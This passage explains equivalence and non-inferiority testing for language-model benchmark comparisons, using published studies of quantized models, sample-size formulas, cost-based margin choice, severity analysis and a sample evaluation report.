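The quantization experiments by Kübler and colleagues show how much a margin can change a conclusion. We can calculate 90% intervals from the published drops and discordance rates if we treat the pooled items as independent. The last column applies a one-point margin, chosen here only for illustration.

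| Model and alteration | Drop in points | p-value for a decline | 90% interval | Compared with one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, 8-bit floating point | −0.04 | 0.60 | −0.35 to 0.26 | Smaller |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit attention | 0.29 | 0.025 | 0.05 to 0.52 | Smaller |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | 0.61 | 0.00001 | 0.37 to 0.85 | Smaller |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention | 0.79 | 0.00002 | 0.48 to 1.10 | Unsettled |
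| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.36 to 2.10 | Larger |

Two of the three "smaller" results are statistically significant declines. The third and fourth rows have almost the same p-value, but only the 70B model's drop is demonstrably under one point. An engineer who would accept a one-point loss for faster software could use that model, even though its accuracy has almost certainly fallen.

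Engineers who care only about drops in score can run a non-inferiority test, the half of the equivalence test that checks whether any drop is smaller than the margin and ignores gains.

### How many items an equivalence claim needs

Discordance determines the standard error, so two models with nearly identical scores can still be hard to prove equivalent. Singh tested the 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models against a two-point margin:

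| | Community compressions of 2023-era models | One vendor's compressions of Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median discordance | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median gap | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Equivalent within two points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different from zero | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

Most comparisons had too few items to show either a difference or equivalence. Many covered a single MMLU subject, with only one or two hundred questions. The counts suggest that 11 comparisons passed both tests, so their gaps were real but smaller than two points.

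For planning, Singh assumes that the true gap is zero and uses

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, d}{m^2}$$

where $d$ is the discordance rate. The 0.842 is meant to give 80% power, but it does so for each one-sided test separately. When the true gap is zero, both tests succeed together only about 60% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives 80% power overall and raises the requirement by 39%. The table lists Singh's figures for a margin of two points and the corrected ones.

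| Benchmark | Median discordance | Items, Singh's formula | Items for 80% power overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | 720 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 9.2% | 1,416 | 1,960 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

Very large benchmarks make trivial gaps statistically significant, but they are also needed to show that a gap is trivial. On MMLU, showing equivalence within one point takes about 12,000 of the benchmark's 14,042 questions. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items, so showing equivalence within half a point would take about 48,000. If the true gap is not zero, the test needs even more items, because it has to detect the smaller distance between the gap and the margin.

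Singh points out that GPQA needs only about a third as many items as MMLU even though it is harder, and concludes that the number needed depends on discordance rather than difficulty. The formula supports this, but the two benchmarks may differ partly because different models were tested on them. GPQA was not on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the source of the community compressions, so its figures come from the vendor's newer models, which disagree with their originals on far fewer items. An evaluator planning a test should measure discordance between the two models on a pilot sample of items.

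### Equivalence claims in practice

Singh also searched method papers, official model cards and vendor documentation for claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. Of 17 such claims, 16 met the inclusion rule. None of the 16 sources stated a margin in advance. Ten described the difference only in words, such as "negligible", and six gave a figure measured during the evaluation. None released item-level results for the tasks behind the claim, although three did so for other tasks.

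The number of items was a smaller problem. Eleven sources gave enough information to check their item counts against a two-point margin, using discordance rates estimated from similar comparisons. Ten had enough items by Singh's formula. The exception was the paper that introduced the GPTQ compression method, with 1,838 items instead of the required 2,010. It would have had enough if the discordance estimate had been slightly lower. Requiring 80% power overall could have left other sources with too few items. Singh does not conclude that any of the claims is false.

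Some recent work does state a margin. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models solve logic puzzles equally well in English and Korean, using a margin of ten points set in advance. Each gap is between one model's scores in the two languages, not between two models. On eight types of puzzle, all 12 models with usable scores were equivalent within the margin, with gaps from −2.7 to +5.0 points.

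Three puzzle types had matching items in both languages, giving 900 pairs per model. On these pairs, McNemar's test gave significant differences for four of the 12 models. All four differences were 4.8 points or less, and all were equivalent within the margin. Choi and colleagues describe them as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". The equivalence is better supported than the difference, because the smallest of the four p-values is about 0.01 and none would remain significant after a correction for 12 tests.

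The margin matches the ten-point deviation from target accuracy that the benchmark allows within each difficulty level, so it is suitable for checking whether translation moves puzzles to a different level. A company deciding whether to offer a service in Korean would probably want a much narrower margin.

An evaluator can also report the tightest margin the data support and leave readers to judge it. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computations of eight language models and asked the models whether anything had changed. The study measured AUROC, here the probability that a model's report ranks an altered run above an unaltered one, so guessing scores 50%. Over 11,216 pairs of runs from two of the models, the AUROC was about 50.07%, and a confidence interval for a related measure excluded chance.

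Instead of choosing a margin, Ferrara calculated the smallest one at which both one-sided tests would be significant. For a gap $g$ this is

$$|g| + 1.645 \times \text{SE}$$

which came to less than 0.11 percentage points. In the example with 50,000 items, the same formula gives 0.73 points. Ferrara argues that an advantage of about one extra correct ranking per thousand would be useless for monitoring an AI system, which is still a judgement about what matters, made after seeing the result.

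The bound also covers only sampling error. Ferrara excluded answers the software could not read, but counting them as reports of no change would have moved the related measure by 32 times its estimated value and reversed its sign. The bound can therefore be much narrower than the uncertainty from a single scoring decision.

### Choosing the margin

Prices and the cost of errors often give a natural margin. Suppose a company sends two million queries a month to a model, and each wrong answer costs $0.30 to put right. If model A costs $6,000 a month more than B, it pays for itself only if it is more accurate by at least

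$$\frac{6{,}000}{2{,}000{,}000 \times 0.30} = 0.01$$

or one percentage point. A lead of 0.5 points would save $3,000, half of the extra cost. This calculation assumes that a point on the benchmark corresponds to a point on the company's own queries, which the company should check on a sample of them. If losses would do more harm than gains would do good, the margin can also be narrower on one side of zero than on the other.

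Variation between runs can set a lower limit on the margin. In the theoretically lossless reruns by Kübler and colleagues, pooled accuracy changed by up to 0.14 points, and the MuSR score changed by 0.53 points when the model ran on older hardware. A company that accepts such changes whenever it moves to new machines would struggle to justify a smaller margin for changing models.

However, large variation is a reason to average more runs, not to widen the margin. Kübler and colleagues cite earlier work in which lossless changes moved the accuracy of reasoning models by up to nine points. With a nine-point margin, a test would miss almost any difference of interest. A new seed can reverse the ranking of training or compression methods, so the standard error for a claim about such a method should include the variation between seeds.

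Wrong answer keys limit how small a meaningful gap can be. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and the models disagree on 10% of those items. If the same model is marked correct each time, perhaps because it has learned the same mistakes, it gains 0.3 points on the other. An evaluator with a margin of 0.2 points would need to correct the keys first, or show that the verdict stays the same without the suspect items.

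Evaluators have to set the margin before they see the scores because otherwise they could choose it to suit the result. With a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.78 points, they could call the lead important by choosing a margin of 0.2 or negligible by choosing 0.8. Singh's audit shows that this is a danger even in careful work. The protocol set a two-point margin, but Singh instead used the largest gap each source reported as the margin for that source. That raised the number of claims with too few items from one to five. A separate exclusion reduced it to four. Singh published that count, then withdrew it ten days later and returned to the two-point margin, which left one claim with too few items.

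### Are margins arbitrary?

Kübler and colleagues object that the two-point rule of thumb for negligible accuracy drops is arbitrary and takes no account of estimation error.

A minimum-effect or equivalence test accounts for estimation error. On 1,000 items with 10% discordance, a true drop of one point would be observed as more than two points about 16% of the time, and the simple rule would then flag it. A minimum-effect test with a two-point margin would almost never flag it, because the lower end of the confidence interval, not just the observed drop, must exceed two points.

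The complaint that the margin is arbitrary is harder to dismiss, because two points is a convention and isn't based on a calculation of costs. But testing against zero also uses a margin, and zero is the right one only when any change would matter, as in the search for software bugs. For a purchase, a one-point margin based on the price difference is better justified than a margin of zero based on habit.

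Kübler and colleagues also argue that no fixed threshold can work across all models and datasets, since removing items on which the models agree increases the gap. The margin would have to grow by the same factor to mean the same thing, so each margin applies only to a particular benchmark and decision. Two buyers can reasonably apply different margins to the same result, as long as the evaluator publishes the interval.

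### Severity: which gaps the data support

Spanos recommends a way to interpret a significant result without choosing a single margin. The method, developed with the philosopher Deborah Mayo, assigns a severity to each claim of the form "A leads by at least $\gamma$ points". Severity is the probability that the lead would have come out smaller than the observed one if the true lead were exactly $\gamma$. In large samples, this is

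$$\text{severity} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g - \gamma}{\text{SE}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. A high value means that a true lead of only $\gamma$ would rarely have produced such a large observed lead, so the data support a lead of at least $\gamma$.

The table applies this to two earlier comparisons, both with a p-value of 0.0004. A leads by 0.5 points on 50,000 items in one and by 3.6 points on 1,000 items in the other.

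| Claim about A's true lead | Severity, 50,000 items | Severity, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| At least 0.3 points | 0.92 | over 0.999 |
| At least 0.5 points | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| At least 1 point | 0.0002 | 0.996 |
| At least 2 points | under 0.0001 | 0.95 |

Both results are strong evidence that A is better, but only the result from the smaller benchmark supports the claim that A leads by one point or more. The claim that the true lead is at least as large as the observed one always has a severity of about 0.5. Spanos uses this to argue that an observed effect size on its own is not good evidence of an effect that large.

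After a non-significant result, severity applies to claims that the gap is at most $\gamma$. In one of Spanos's examples, the average of 100 observations is 0.317 above the null value, just short of significance. The data support, with a severity of 0.8, the claim that the true mean is at most 0.481 above the null value.

Numerically, these are one-sided confidence limits at every possible level. Spanos rejects that interpretation because a confidence level describes how often a procedure succeeds, whereas severity concerns a particular claim and result. In practice, an evaluator who reports a confidence interval has already given most of this information.

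Severity also requires judgement, because someone has to decide how much is enough. Spanos applies the method to a coefficient of 0.004 with a standard error of 0.002, from an economics study with 24.7 million observations, and the largest effect the method supports is 0.0000001. This limit is almost zero because Spanos requires a severity of 0.977, which places it two standard errors below the estimate. At the level of 0.8 that Spanos uses elsewhere, the limit would be about 0.0023, more than half of the estimate. If the standard error ignores clusters or seeds, every severity calculated from it is wrong too.

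### A sample report

Singh proposes that anyone claiming equivalence should state a margin, give the result of a paired test at that margin, report discordance next to the gap, compare the number of items with the number required, and provide item-level results. The invented report below includes all of these, along with the clusters and the setup. The 50,000 questions now come in groups of ten about the same passage, which widens the intervals slightly.

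| | |
|---|---|
| **Margin** | 1.0 point, fixed before the run; below this, A's accuracy does not cover its higher price |
| **Scores** | A 71.5%, B 71.0% |
| **Gap** | 0.50 points |
| **95% interval** | 0.20 to 0.80 points |
| **90% interval** | 0.25 to 0.75 points |
| **Discordance rate** | 10.0% (only A right on 2,625 items, only B right on 2,375) |
| **Items and clusters** | 50,000 questions on 5,000 passages; design effect 1.2 |
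| **Items required** | About 30,000 for 80% power if the true gap is 0.5 points |
| **Test against zero** | p = 0.001 |
| **Equivalence test, ±1 point** | p = 0.0006 |
| **Setup** | One prompt, one scoring rule, one run of each finished model |
| **Item-level scores** | Released, with passage labels and an identifier for each exact prompt |
| **Verdict** | A scores higher, but by less than the margin |

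The prompt identifiers let readers confirm that both models answered the same questions. Singh found leaderboard entries in which a compressed model and its original shared no questions on a given task, which the overall scores could not show.

A buyer with a margin of 0.1 points can reach the opposite verdict from the same report, because the whole 95% interval lies above 0.1. With the item-level scores, that buyer can also drop suspect questions or group the passages by source before deciding. A file of these scores takes only a few megabytes for a benchmark of a few thousand items.
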